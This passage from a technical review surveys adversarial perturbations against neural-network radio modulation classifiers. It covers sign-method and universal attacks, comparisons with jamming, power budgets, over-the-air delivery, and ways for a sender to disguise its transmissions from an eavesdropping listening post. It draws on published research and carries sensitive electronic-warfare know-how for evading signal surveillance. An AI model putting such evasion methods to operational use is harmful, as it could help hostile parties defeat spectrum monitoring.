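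Researchers can compare a network that classifies modulations with the likelihood test, which is the best possible classifier if the only disturbance is noise of a known kind. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) point out in *SafeAMC* that the way to disguise a signal from that classifier with the least power is to move each received symbol towards the nearest point in the target modulation's constellation, the pattern of clusters on a plot of I against Q. They generated signals in sixteen modulations at an SNR of 20 dB, trained a network on them and computed perturbations to make it report BPSK.

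For the ordinary network, a perturbation with a PSR of −20 dB moved the symbols in seemingly random directions but raised the network's confidence that the signal was BPSK. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021), found the same with a QPSK signal, whose symbols drifted very slightly towards the BPSK points overall, though most moved the wrong way. So the perturbation matches the network's weights much more closely than it matches the physical difference between the two modulations.

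Maroto and colleagues then retrained the network on perturbed signals, a defence called adversarial training. Perturbations computed against the retrained network moved the symbols further towards the BPSK points. One of them still failed to make the network classify a QPSK signal as BPSK, although a smaller shift had fooled the ordinary network. Adversarial training forces the attacker to make physically meaningful changes to the signal, which takes more power. However, *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists poor performance against attacks absent from the training as the main weakness of this defence.

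### What the experiments measured

Sadeghi and Larsson tested their search on RML2016.10a, whose 220,000 signals cover 20 SNRs from −20 to 18 dB. Half of the signals were used for training and half for testing. The target was VT-CNN2, a public network design, and the attacker knew the network completely and each signal exactly.

They plotted accuracy against the perturbation-to-noise ratio for signals at three SNRs. At all three, the network mislabelled every signal once the perturbation was as strong as the noise already in the signal. For a signal with an SNR of 10 dB, that is a PSR of −10 dB. Accuracy had already fallen a lot when the perturbation was ten or more times weaker than the noise.

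Flowers and colleagues attacked a similar network trained on the same dataset. They used the sign method without searching for the least power needed, and added no noise to the perturbed signals. At a PSR of −30 dB, the perturbation still did more harm than Gaussian noise of equal power. At −10 dB, it made the network less accurate than random guessing, which is right one time in eleven. Gaussian noise had to be 8 dB stronger, at a PSR of about −2 dB, to do the same damage.

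Classifiers that sort signals by other criteria fail in the same way. In *Intelligent Jamming of Deep Neural Network Based Signal Classification for Shared Spectrum*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler trained networks to classify signals as Wi-Fi, LTE or 5G from 512 IQ samples at a time. The sign method, with full knowledge of one network, cut its accuracy to 8.3% and made it label 92% of the LTE signals as 5G. A network that had merely lost the signal in noise would still be right by luck about a third of the time, so accuracy this low requires a push in a consistent direction.

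Some errors take little power to cause because the modulations really are close together. When Flowers and colleagues increased the perturbation on single signals, the network mislabelled a BPSK signal once the PSR rose above −15 dB, but a 16-QAM signal needed only −30 dB, and at high power the network took it for 64-QAM. The 64-QAM points form a finer version of the 16-QAM grid. Moving every 16-QAM symbol to the nearest 64-QAM point takes a PSR of about −14 dB, and moving it halfway, where the signal fits both modulations about equally well, takes about −20 dB. Maroto and colleagues found that their retrained network could no longer separate the two at a PSR of −20 dB, and they suspected that the perturbation had by then really changed the modulation. The rough calculation supports that suspicion. It also suggests that the network studied by Flowers and colleagues failed at about a tenth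 of the power needed to confuse an ideal classifier, although that comparison rests on one signal.

### Why 8 dB is not 24 dB

The 24 dB figure is the ratio of the noise power to the perturbation power needed to move one score of a linear classifier by the same typical amount. The 8 dB figure is the gap between two measured curves at the point where a network's average accuracy over 11 modulations has fallen below random guessing. Several things reduce the second figure.

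The sign method aligns the perturbation only partly, because it changes every input number by the same amount, including those that hardly affect the score. If the 256 slopes followed a bell curve, equal steps would achieve only 2/π of the power gain of a perfectly aligned perturbation, a loss of about 2 dB. The loss is greater if a few inputs matter much more than the rest.

Networks are also nonlinear. The sign method measures the slopes only at the original signal, and a perturbation with a PSR of −10 dB may be large enough for the slopes to change. In experiments reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), networks were significantly more nonlinear along the direction of the sign method than along random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. The linear example is therefore a guide to the size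 of the effect but a poor predictor for any one network.

Noise is more effective against a real classifier than in the example because it can push a signal towards any of ten wrong labels instead of one. In RML2016.10a, it may even push signals towards one label in particular. Maroto and colleagues note that, because of errors in making the dataset, the signals labelled AM-DSB, a form of amplitude modulation, consist of Gaussian noise. A network trained on them may well classify any signal with enough noise added as AM-DSB.

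A better attack would widen the 8 dB gap. Maroto and colleagues used a twenty-step attack on a later and harder dataset with 24 modulations and 1,024 IQ samples per signal. At a PSR of −20 dB, a network much like the one in the 2019 study fell from 45.2% accuracy to 5.1%, close to the 4.2% expected from guessing. A ResNet, a more modern design, fell from 60.8% to 17.7%. However, these results come from longer inputs, and input length itself affects the results.

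### Longer recordings

Engineers lengthen a classifier's input to improve its accuracy, as they lengthen a radar pulse or a spreading pattern to increase processing gain. Flowers and colleagues tested whether a longer input also helps an attacker. They made a dataset of five modulations (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM) with SNRs from 0 to 20 dB and small errors in centre frequency. They trained three copies of one network that differed only in input length (128, 256 or 512 IQ samples).

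On clean signals, the network with the longest input was the most accurate at every SNR. Under the sign method with direct access, the 256-sample network overtook it at a PSR of only about −55 dB. Above −15 dB the ranking was reversed, with the shortest input the most accurate and the longest the least. Flowers and colleagues concluded that a designer has to weigh the gain in accuracy from a longer input against a larger attack surface.

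Doubling the length of a correlator doubles the total produced by the true signal and the total produced by a matched attacker, while the total from noise grows by less. The attacker therefore needs the same PSR as before. If a longer input makes a network easier to fool at a fixed PSR, something besides ordinary processing gain must be responsible.

A likely reason is that a longer input lets a network use fainter clues, because averaging over more samples makes them detectable in noise. A faint clue takes little power to reverse. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) works through a linear case in which the clue in each input shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The total length of the perturbation needed to reverse the decision stays the same, while the classifier withstands more and more random noise. With 2,500 inputs, it tolerates noise at least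 15 times as large as the adversarial perturbation. Good performance in noise is therefore weak evidence of good performance against an attacker, and a longer input can improve one while harming the other.

### Rivals better than Gaussian noise

All the comparisons so far set a computed perturbation against Gaussian noise. *On the Capacity of Rate-Adaptive Packetized Wireless Communication Links under Jamming* (2012) calls a jammer that spreads such noise evenly over the band "the most benign jammer", but also notes that Gaussian jamming is the most effective kind for reducing a channel's capacity. Capacity is the highest rate at which an ideally coded link could carry data. Real radios use fixed modulations that fall short of this ideal, and against those a jammer can do better than Gaussian noise.

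Amuru and Buehrer's *Optimal Jamming against Digital Modulation* begins with a simple example. A BPSK sender transmits +1 or −1, and a jammer with equal power transmits its own random +1s and −1s in sync with the sender. Half the time the two signals match, and the receiver gets +2 or −2 and decodes the bit correctly. The rest of the time they cancel to zero and the receiver has to guess, so it gets a quarter of all bits wrong. Gaussian noise of the same power causes errors in about 16% of bits, and would need about 3.4 dB more power to reach a quarter.

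They then worked out the best jamming signal for several modulations in the presence of background noise. It never needs more than two strengths in each of the I and Q directions. Against a 16-QAM link with jamming 10 dB above the noise, a steady QPSK signal is best when the link is weak, but the jammer should switch on and off when the link is stronger. At a PSR of −18 dB, it should transmit only about 6% of the time, at sixteen times its average power. Continuous jamming at the same average power would hardly ever push a symbol over a boundary, while a few strong pulses push some symbols well over. Sadeghi and Larsson's search similarly saves power by using only enough to reach the boundary.

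Amuru and Buehrer maximise the receiver's errors subject to a limit on power, as does anyone who computes an adversarial perturbation. Jamming researchers were already computing signals against a mathematical model of a receiver in 1983, thirty years before adversarial examples had a name. That year, McEliece and Rodemich's *A Study of Optimal Abstract Jamming Strategies vs. Noncoherent MFSK* analysed radios that send each symbol as one of several tones. It concluded that the best jammer with limited energy transmits tones in part of the band, and that the sender can recover 3 dB by varying its signal strength at random.

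These jammers are designed from a textbook model of the receiver, while an adversarial perturbation is computed from trained weights. They are also designed without knowledge of which symbol the sender is transmitting, so the jamming signal has to work on average. In the direct-access experiments, the attacker sees the whole signal before computing the perturbation, which explains some of the perturbation's advantage over noise. An attacker who knew each BPSK bit in advance could make the receiver get every bit wrong with slightly more power than the sender, whereas noise cannot raise the error rate above one half.

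Structured jamming loses much of its advantage when the jammer's signal is not aligned with the target's. Amuru and Buehrer found that an unknown phase reduced the jammer's gain by 1 to 2 dB, and that a random timing error brought its performance close to that of pulsed noise. *On Jamming Against Wireless Networks* (2015) reports that BPSK jamming of a BPSK link beats Gaussian noise in a steady channel, but that the two do equally well when the jammer does not know how the channel varies. Alignment is possible at least in the laboratory. In *Adversarial Jamming for a More Effective Constellation Attack* (2022), a waveform whose amplitude, phase and timing were computed for a 16-QAM link beat noise and two partly optimised signals in simulation and on hardware.

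In all these studies the victim is a receiver trying to decode data. Research on modulation classifiers has kept to the weaker comparison, Gaussian noise. As late as 2025, *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* supports its claim about the power of adversarial interference by comparing it with Gaussian noise of equal power. That leaves open how much of the 8 dB would remain if the comparison were with a signal that a competent jammer would choose.

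A cover transmitter could provide a benchmark by adding random BPSK of its own to our BPSK burst, a quarter of a cycle out of phase and in step with the symbols. At equal power, a PSR of 0 dB, the two clusters become four at the corners of a square. The listening post then receives real QPSK, and even an ideal classifier would label it QPSK. Designing this signal requires no knowledge of the classifier or of the bits in the burst. At −10 dB, where the sign method already drives a network's accuracy below guessing, the same signal produces a rectangle about three times as wide as it is tall, which matches none of the modulations on the classifier's list. An easy experiment would show how a trained network labels that rectangle.

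## Getting a perturbation to the receiver over the air

If a separate friendly transmitter sends a perturbation to cover our BPSK burst, the perturbation reaches the listening post by its own path, and the post's receiver then filters and samples the combined signal. Each of these steps can weaken the perturbation or change its shape. The perturbation went through none of them in the direct-access experiments that showed the 8 dB advantage over noise.

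### A power budget

In free space, radio power falls with the square of the distance. If both transmitters have the same kind of antenna, the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) at the listening post is

PSR = (Pₐ / Pₛ) × (dₛ / dₐ)²

Here Pₐ and dₐ are the cover transmitter's power and its distance from the post, and Pₛ and dₛ are the sender's. Suppose the sender transmits 5 W from 2 km away and the cover transmitter is 20 km away. Because of the distance, each watt from the cover transmitter arrives 100 times weaker than a watt from the sender. To reach a PSR of −10 dB, or one tenth, the cover transmitter needs ten times the sender's power, which is 50 W. A noise jammer in the same place needs a PSR of about −2 dB, 8 dB more, to do the same damage, which takes about 63 times the sender's power, or 315 W.

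| Distance compared with the sender's | Power for a perturbation at −10 dB | Power for noise at −2 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1 times the sender's | 0.63 times |
| Twice | 0.4 times | 2.5 times |
| Ten times | 10 times | 63 times |

With equal power, the perturbing transmitter could be about 2.5 times as far away as the noise jammer. Buildings and terrain reduce that advantage because they make received power fall faster than the inverse square of the distance. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) used an exponent of 2.7 to represent a city. With that exponent, at ten times the sender's distance from the receiver, the perturbing transmitter would need about 50 times the sender's power and the noise jammer about 316 times. With equal power, the perturbing transmitter could in that case be only about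 twice as far away as the noise jammer.

Antennas can change the power a cover transmitter needs more than the choice of waveform does. In the free-space example, a cover transmitter that concentrates its power tenfold towards the post needs only as much power as the sender. But if the post aims a directional antenna at the sender and receives signals from the cover transmitter's direction 20 dB more weakly, the cover transmitter needs a hundred times as much power. The same gains and losses apply to noise jammers.

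### What the path does to the waveform

Copies of the perturbation reach the receiver by several routes, some of them reflections, and reinforce or cancel one another. Engineers call the resulting changes in strength fading. The path also rotates the perturbation's phase by one full turn for every wavelength travelled. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so 3 cm of extra path inverts the perturbation.

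The linear classifier from the previous section illustrates how phase rotation weakens a perturbation. If the best perturbation for one IQ sample is (a, b), with a added to I and b to Q, rotating it by an angle φ gives (a cos φ − b sin φ, a sin φ + b cos φ). The classifier's weights are proportional to a and b, so the effect on its score is proportional to (a² + b²) cos φ. At 60° the perturbation has half its intended effect, and the attacker needs 6 dB more power to compensate, which cancels most of the 8 dB advantage. At 90° it has no effect, and at 180° it makes the correct label more likely. Rotation doesn't weaken noise in this way, because the effect of noise doesn't depend on its phase.

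The phase also drifts, because no two radios have exactly the same reference frequency. A frequency offset of 0.1% of the sampling rate rotates a signal by about 46° over 128 samples.

The receiver's own circuits are another obstacle. Flowers and colleagues list three effects they did not simulate: filters remove high frequencies, amplifiers distort the waveform, and the analog-to-digital converter rounds the signal to fixed levels. The BPSK signals in their tests, with eight samples per symbol, occupy about 17% of the sampled band. If a perturbation spread its power evenly over the whole band, a filter as wide as the signal would remove all but 17% of it, a loss of nearly 8 dB. White noise would lose as much, but a competent noise jammer would put its power inside the signal's band. A perturbation with a PSR of −30 dB changes each value by about 0.008, roughly one step of an eight-bit converter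 covering −1 to +1.

### Errors of a few samples

Flowers and colleagues measured how noise, timing errors and frequency errors affect perturbations computed for one particular signal. They simulated the "self protect" arrangement, in which the perturbation stays synchronized with the signal and the receiver's errors affect both together. This made delivery easier than it would be for a cover transmitter.

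The timing test divided the transmission into blocks of 128 samples, with a perturbation computed for each block. A listening post does not know where the blocks begin. When it started four samples (half a symbol) late, the classifier regained about 20 percentage points of accuracy at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −12 dB. The same delay hardly affected its accuracy on unperturbed signals. Of the 128 samples in the window, 124 still carried the perturbation computed for them, but each had moved four places along the network's input. Delays longer than one symbol weakened the attack only slightly more.

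In the frequency test, the classifier was trained on signals with offsets of up to 1% of the sampling rate. An offset of 0.1% still raised its accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10 points, at SNRs of both 10 and 20 dB. The offset rotated the signal and the perturbation together, moving both away from the point where the attacker computed the slopes.

Noise can also undo a perturbation. At a PSR of −8 dB, a post mislabelled a clean recording of a BPSK signal nearly every time, but labelled the signal correctly about 20% of the time at an SNR of 10 dB. Flowers and colleagues saw no such recovery with QPSK. Noise is a particular problem for Sadeghi and Larsson's search, because it stops just past the boundary between two labels. A transmitted perturbation therefore needs some margin beyond that boundary.

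A defender could exploit these weaknesses. Flowers and colleagues suggest classifying several copies of a signal with slightly different time and frequency offsets, which may reveal a perturbation or even recover the right label. The extra computation would reduce how much of the spectrum a small receiver could monitor in real time.

### One perturbation for every signal

A more basic problem is that a separate transmitter cannot finish computing one of these perturbations until the signal it disguises has been sent, because the perturbation depends on all 128 samples of that signal. A cooperating sender could supply its data in advance, but that would require another protected link, and the two radios would still have to synchronize their transmissions.

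A universal perturbation avoids this because one fixed pattern works on most signals. Sadeghi and Larsson compute it as follows:

1. Collect some signals of the kind the classifier will receive, with their correct labels. They used 50 when they measured the computing time.
2. For each signal, compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label. Divide it by its own length, so that every signal counts equally.
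3. Stack the 50 directions as the rows of a table with 256 columns.
4. Find the table's first principal component. This is the direction v, of length 1, that makes the sum of (nᵢ · v)² as large as possible, where nᵢ is the direction in row i.
5. Multiply v by the largest length the power limit allows.

The fourth step is easier to see with two inputs instead of 256. If three signals have the directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), the first principal component is (1, 0), the part they share. It leaves out the parts that differ from signal to signal. Because the sum uses squares, v and −v get the same score, although they push a given signal in opposite directions. It therefore makes sense for an attacker to try both and keep the better one.

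At a PSR of −10 dB, the universal perturbation cut the classifier's accuracy by half. The method took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an older method from image research that fooled the classifier less often. The universal pattern is considerably less effective than the input-specific search, which fooled the network every time at this PSR when the SNR was 10 dB. In the power budget, a 50 W cover transmitter using the universal pattern would roughly halve the classifier's accuracy. The 8 dB saving over noise may not apply to this pattern, since Flowers and colleagues measured it with input-specific perturbations.

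Sadeghi and Larsson then shifted the pattern by a random number of samples, moving the samples that fell off the end to the beginning. A listening post would receive the same thing from a transmitter repeating the pattern continuously. The shifted versions were nearly as damaging as the original, even though the researchers had computed them on a different network from the one they attacked. They do not explain why shifting made so little difference. The result means an attacker would not need to synchronise with the sender, but they showed this only in a simulation without fading, phase rotation or frequency error.

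A universal perturbation could in principle also work when its phase at the receiver is unknown. No pattern can work at every phase against a linear classifier with two labels, because opposite phases have opposite effects. But a network with many labels may have a wrong label in both directions, so the perturbation could cause an error either way. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, randomized the signals' phases while computing their universal perturbation and found this crucial for transmission over a real path.

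They also computed a separate perturbation for each modulation. This worked better than a single perturbation for all modulations, and it suits a cover transmitter, which normally knows the modulation its own side is using. In simulation, both kinds eventually lost all their effect as Sandler and colleagues added more noise after the perturbation, while an input-specific attack still worked with noise as strong as the perturbation. Both also pushed signals towards a few wrong labels, mostly one form of amplitude modulation, so the attacker had little choice of which error to cause.

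### Knowing the path

An attacker who knows how the path will change the perturbation can compensate in advance. Kim and colleagues simulated a path with distance loss, random obstruction and fading, which together multiplied each sample by its own factor h. Perturbations that did not account for the path had almost no effect at low power.

Multiplying each sample of the perturbation by the complex conjugate of its channel gain h uses power more effectively than dividing by h. Both methods cancel the phase rotation. Division makes the perturbation arrive as intended, but it puts the most power into the samples that the path weakens most. Suppose one sample passes at full strength (h = 1), another at a tenth (h = 0.1), and the classifier is equally sensitive to both. Division puts 100 times as much power into the weak sample as into the strong one, while multiplication puts 100 times as much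 into the strong one. For the same total power, multiplication has five times the combined effect on the score of a linear classifier, a gain of 14 dB. Communications engineers also multiply by the conjugate to focus a transmission on one receiver.

In the simulations of Kim and colleagues, multiplying also beat dividing, and attacks that allowed any wrong label usually did best. The strongest attacks assumed that the attacker knew the network, the received signal and the exact path, and that its signal arrived in step with the sender's. When the researchers relaxed these assumptions, a universal perturbation designed with exact knowledge of the path did better than attacks designed with only its statistics, so knowing the path was more useful than knowing the message. When the attacker also had to use a substitute network with a different design, the attack did no better at high power than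 one that ignored the path.

It is hard to see how an attacker could learn the path to a listening post. Radios normally learn a path by exchanging known signals, or by listening to the other side's transmissions and assuming the path is the same in both directions. A listening post transmits nothing, so neither method works. Calculating the path from a map would require distances accurate to a small fraction of a wavelength, and the result would be wrong as soon as either side moved.

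An attacker may also face several receivers. Kim and colleagues found that a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different path. One transmission designed jointly for the two paths could fool both receivers, but the attacker had to know both paths.

More antennas help only if the attacker has similar knowledge. *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) simulated an attacker that knew the network, the signal and the path from each of its antennas. Sending each symbol of the perturbation from whichever antenna had the strongest path at that moment reduced accuracy far more than using a single antenna with the same total power. Choosing one antenna for the whole signal helped only slightly. Separate attackers that divided the same power equally did no better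 than one, because they did not coordinate and each pushed towards its own choice of wrong label. Random noise was still ineffective when sent through the best antenna at each moment.

### A general formulation

Restuccia, D’Oro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, wrote these attacks as one optimisation problem, which Restuccia, D’Oro and colleagues (2022) extended under the same title with tests on real radios. The attacker chooses a waveform φ to

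maximise Σₛ Σ꜀ ω꜀ f꜀(zₛ) subject to g(zₛ) ≤ 0

Here zₛ is the mixture that the classifier receives in case s, and f꜀ is the probability that the network assigns to label c. The weights ω꜀ depend on the attacker's aim. To cause any error, the attacker sets the weight of the correct label to −1 and the other weights to 0. To cause a particular error, it also sets the weight of the wanted label to +1. The limits g cover the attacker's energy, the bit error rate at the legitimate receiver and any other restriction on the attack. Summing over many cases makes the solution work for a range of messages.

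Restuccia and colleagues model the path to the receiver as a filter, so each received sample contains the current transmitted sample plus delayed and weakened copies of earlier ones, as reflections would produce. Their attacker repeats a short waveform, which they do not assume lines up with the sender's signal. The gradient-based version of the attack still needs a copy of the network, and because the gradient also depends on the path, the attacker must estimate or simulate the path too.

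The attack was tested on a modulation classifier with 24 labels and 1,024 IQ samples per input, which was 60% accurate before the attack. The attack cut accuracy to about a third of that without fading, and to half of that with simulated fading and a strong signal.

### Tests with real radios

Restuccia and colleagues trained a network to tell apart five real radios of the same model by tiny flaws in their circuits, and it was right 59% of the time. When five attacking radios replayed exact recordings of the originals, the network accepted them as the originals only 30% of the time, against the 20% expected by chance. The path, and presumably the attackers' own circuits, had changed the signals. Waveforms modified using feedback from the network's output succeeded up to 97% of the time.

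That result does not carry over easily to a listening post. The radios sent Wi-Fi signals, and the receiver used Wi-Fi's known training sequences to remove most of the path's effects before classification. A post that hasn't yet identified the modulation can't do that. The attacker would also get no feedback from the post.

Sandler and colleagues tested modulation classifiers by sending signals at 5 GHz between two software-defined radios, whose waveforms are set by a computer, over distances of 4 to 16 feet. One of the 16-foot tests had no clear line of sight. The received signal weakened by 11.8 dB over this range, close to the 12 dB expected in free space for a fourfold increase in distance. The classifier's accuracy was 5.4 points lower in the 4-foot test than in simulation on ordinary signals, and 3.7 points lower on perturbed ones. The perturbation therefore survived transmission, though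 over a very short path.

Sandler and colleagues also report that the perturbation worked when a separate device sent it, and they propose that one well-equipped drone could broadcast it to cover a swarm of simpler ones. However, their experiment left out one of the main difficulties, frequency offset, because a cable synchronised the two radios' clocks. A listening post will not share a clock with the transmitters, and an offset of 0.1% was enough to weaken the input-specific attacks of Flowers and colleagues. The random phases used in computing the perturbation may partly protect against this, since a slow drift resembles a phase error that changes gradually.

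### Where jammers already have to be

Electronic-warfare planners already sort jammers by position. A self-protection jammer is on the aircraft it protects, an escort jammer flies with the aircraft it protects, and a stand-off jammer works from beyond the range of enemy weapons.

A sender that adds a perturbation to its own signal is like an aircraft that carries a jammer to protect itself from radar, but in one way its task is easier. The radar echo travels both ways and the jamming only one, so when the aircraft halves its distance, the jamming becomes 6 dB stronger at the radar and the echo 12 dB stronger. Below some distance the echo overcomes noise jamming, which engineers call burn-through. A perturbation and its message both travel one way, so the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) stays the same at any distance. A closer listener also receives a cleaner signal, and Flowers and colleagues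 think perturbations on 16-QAM may work best in that case. Against a distant listener, they suggest that lower power or a directional antenna may protect the sender better.

A cover transmitter beside the sender resembles an escort jammer. It lies in nearly the same direction as the sender and has a similar path loss, so the listener's antenna cannot easily separate the two. A cover transmitter far from the sender resembles a stand-off jammer. Its signal loses strength over the distance and arrives from a direction in which the listener's antenna is less sensitive. Classical jammers face the same constraints, but a perturbation needs less power, so these constraints limit it somewhat less.

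Alignment is harder for the cover transmitter than for most jammers. A jammer receives a new copy of the radar's waveform with every pulse, and for range gate pull-off it only has to place its own copy within a gate several microseconds wide. At ten million samples per second, the sampling rate of many modern radios, a shift of four samples is 0.4 microseconds. The phase requirement is even stricter, and the cover transmitter receives nothing from the listening post that it could use to measure phase.

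Jammers of communications links have always faced silent receivers, so they have used waveforms that need little alignment. Amuru and Buehrer's structured jammers, for example, worked nearly as well without the phase. A universal perturbation similarly gives up much of the precision that makes input-specific perturbations so powerful, so that a transmitter can repeat one pattern without listening to the sender. It is uncertain how much advantage it keeps over a well-designed jamming signal, since published studies compare it only with noise.

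## Disguising a transmission and imitating another sender

A sender that adds a perturbation to its own signal avoids most of the alignment problems of a separate transmitter, because the message and the perturbation leave the same antenna together. But the sender wants the listening post to misread the modulation of the BPSK burst while headquarters decodes every bit, even though both receive the same perturbed waveform, apart from differences in noise and path.

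### What the friendly receiver pays

Flowers and colleagues simulated this arrangement, giving the sender full knowledge of the listening post's network. They computed perturbations with the sign method, added noise, and ran the result through both the classifier and an ordinary demodulator. A perturbed link has more bit errors than a clean one at the same SNR. The sender can restore the old error rate by transmitting with more power, and the increase in decibels measures how much the disguise degrades the link.

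| Modulation | PSR | Price at the intended receiver |
|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −8 dB | About 2 dB more power, starting from an SNR of 10 dB |
| BPSK | −4 dB | About 4 dB more power, starting from an SNR of 10 dB |
| 8PSK | −8 dB | Some bit errors even without noise |
| 16-QAM | −4 dB | About 16% of bits wrong even without noise |
| 16-QAM | 0 dB | About 25% of bits wrong even without noise |

Of the two options for hiding BPSK, the one with the smaller dB penalty is partly undone by noise at an SNR of 10 dB, while the other brings the classifier's accuracy close to zero. Hiding QPSK also carries a penalty of about 4 dB, and the classifier is then right less than 20% of the time.

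The modulations differ because their points are spaced differently. If the average power is 1, the BPSK points lie at +1 and −1, and a perturbation has to move a symbol by a full unit to flip its bit. Neighbouring 16-QAM points are only 0.63 apart, so a push of 0.32 is enough, which takes a tenth of the power. A perturbation at −4 dB that splits its power evenly between I and Q, and that the receiver's filter leaves intact, moves a symbol by about 0.45 on each axis. That can cause errors in 16-QAM but is not enough by itself to flip a BPSK bit. Flowers and colleagues concluded that perturbations this strong on 16-QAM would often harm the friendly receiver more than the eavesdropper.

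The extra power needed is probably a little higher than this. The reported SNR appears to count only the energy of the message. If so, the perturbation adds about 0.6 dB at a PSR of −8 dB and 1.5 dB at −4 dB. The extra power needed to get the signal mislabelled also lets the enemy detect the sender from farther away. In free space, a signal that is 4 dB stronger falls to a given strength at 1.6 times the distance.

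Error-correcting codes reduce the damage to the friendly link. DelVecchio (2020), in *Enhancing Communications Aware Evasion Attacks on RFML Spectrum Sensing Systems*, trained a neural network to produce the perturbations, with one penalty when the signal is recognised and another when the friendly link is disturbed. Because each bit is either right or wrong, the bit error rate alone has no useful gradient for training, so for the second penalty DelVecchio multiplied it by the distance between the clean and perturbed symbols, which changes smoothly.

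The sender then added a Hamming code, which transmits seven bits for every four bits of data and can repair one wrong bit in each seven. If a perturbation flips only one bit in a block, the receiver can still recover the data. For QPSK, a network trained with the code produced fewer bit errors than one trained without it, and disguised the signal as well or nearly as well. In a preliminary test with a longer code, DelVecchio matched the network's layers to the length of the code blocks and lowered the eavesdropper's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, although the friendly link got worse. Sending the code's extra bits takes more bandwidth or time.

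### Keeping the perturbation inside the signal's band

The classifiers in these experiments take in a much wider band than the signal occupies, and perturbations tend to spread across all of it, partly because of the training. The friendly receiver filters out everything beyond the signal's band, so energy there causes it no bit errors. DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020), in *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*, found that a network trained mainly to protect the friendly link put much of the perturbation outside the signal's main band.

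The listening post can apply the same filter, which may remove most of the attack. An operator can also easily notice the excess energy on a spectrum display, and it can interfere with neighbouring channels or break the limits of the frequency assignment.

DelVecchio and colleagues changed what the network minimises. Their starting point was the weighted sum

total = α × evasion + β × communication + γ × power

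in which the weights add up to 1. Evasion is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the eavesdropper's network assigns to the true modulation, communication is the penalty for disturbing the friendly link, and power is the PSR written as a fraction. They replaced the power term with a "spectral deception loss", which compares the frequency content of the perturbation with that of the original signal, point by point. One version averages the squares of the differences. The other uses the Huber function, which for a difference of size d is

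d²/2 if d ≤ 1, and d − 1/2 if d > 1

so that a few very large differences, which are common early in training, do not dominate the average.

The squared version kept the perturbation only slightly closer to the signal's band than the old power term had. The Huber version kept it much closer, but with the same weights it caused far more bit errors. Raising the weight on communication from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the errors and weakened the disguise, while the spectrum kept roughly the same shape. DelVecchio and colleagues judged the shape mainly by looking at plots.

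They also found that training on the squared version alone brought the bit error rate down to that of an unperturbed signal. This is probably because a perturbation whose spectrum exactly matches the signal's is a copy of the signal, and adding a copy only makes the signal stronger. A spectral term can keep a perturbation in the right band, but training needs something else to make the perturbation cause bit errors.

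DelVecchio's thesis contains a simpler remedy for some radios. The sender perturbs the symbols before the transmitter's shaping filter turns them into a waveform, so the filter confines the message and the perturbation to the same band. The method did slightly worse on bit errors and evasion. It needs access to the inside of the transmitter, which an older radio may not allow, and a separate cover transmitter cannot use it. It works only for modulations such as PSK and QAM, whose symbols are points on the I and Q plane.

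A sender can also filter its signal instead of adding a perturbation to it. *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification* (2020) proposes passing the whole signal through a digital filter that shifts power between frequencies to mislead the classifier. The sender then doesn't have to divide its power between the message and a perturbation, which matters most for a small radio already transmitting at maximum power.

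Later work accounted for the filter when calculating the perturbation. *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2022) looks for a perturbation that fools the classifier, stays below a maximum size, and has as little energy as possible outside the signal's spectrum. *Dual-Domain Constraints* also limits the perturbation in time. Its attack takes ten small steps along the gradient, passing the gradient through a model of the eavesdropper's filter before each step. The sender can guess that filter fairly well because it knows the bandwidth of its own signal. The attack then keeps the perturbation only in the parts of the signal that influenced the network most.

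The test used 26 modulations, signals with an SNR of 18 dB, a PSR of −20 dB and a classifier that the attacker knew completely. Without a filter, the sign method fooled the classifier on 92% of signals and the new method on 93%. After a filter that kept 135 kHz of a 200 kHz band, the sign method fooled it on 41% and the new method on 90%.

That filter lowered the PSR of the sign method's perturbation by only 1.6 dB. Such a small loss of power is unlikely to halve the success rate. More likely, the filter changed the perturbation's shape so that it matched the network's weights less well. If so, a listening post could weaken a carelessly designed perturbation with a filter that most receivers already have, even where there is little empty spectrum around the signal.

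A perturbation that passes through the enemy's filter also passes through the friendly one, so headquarters can no longer filter it out. *Dual-Domain Constraints* reports no bit error rates, so it is unclear how much this degrades headquarters' reception. The effect should be negligible for BPSK at a PSR of −20 dB. The dataset also includes 256-QAM, whose points are so close together that an evenly spread perturbation of that strength would move a symbol about nine tenths of the way to the nearest boundary, leaving almost no margin for noise.

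### A different classifier, or the same one with doubts

A perturbation computed for one classifier may have much less effect on another that processes the signal differently. *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries* (2020) tested perturbations with 2% of the signal's power, a PSR of −17 dB. They cut the accuracy of a network that takes IQ samples as input from 98.9% to 23.6%, but had much less effect on networks that take the signal's frequency content. A post that ran both kinds and compared the labels would at least notice a disagreement.

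Wang and Wang (2026) state in *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion* that perturbations have limited effect on classifiers built on expert features. But Wong and colleagues cite an experiment in which perturbations misled older statistical classifiers, so the question is not settled.

Wang and Wang instead change the signal so that it really has the properties of another modulation. To imitate a higher-order modulation, the sender replaces each symbol with one chosen at random from a group of points in the larger constellation. If the sender uses every point equally often, the result is the larger constellation, and no classifier can identify the original modulation from the statistics of the points. But the points are closer together, so bit errors rise. The sender therefore uses optimisation to make the probabilities of choosing each point as nearly equal as a set limit on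 bit errors allows.

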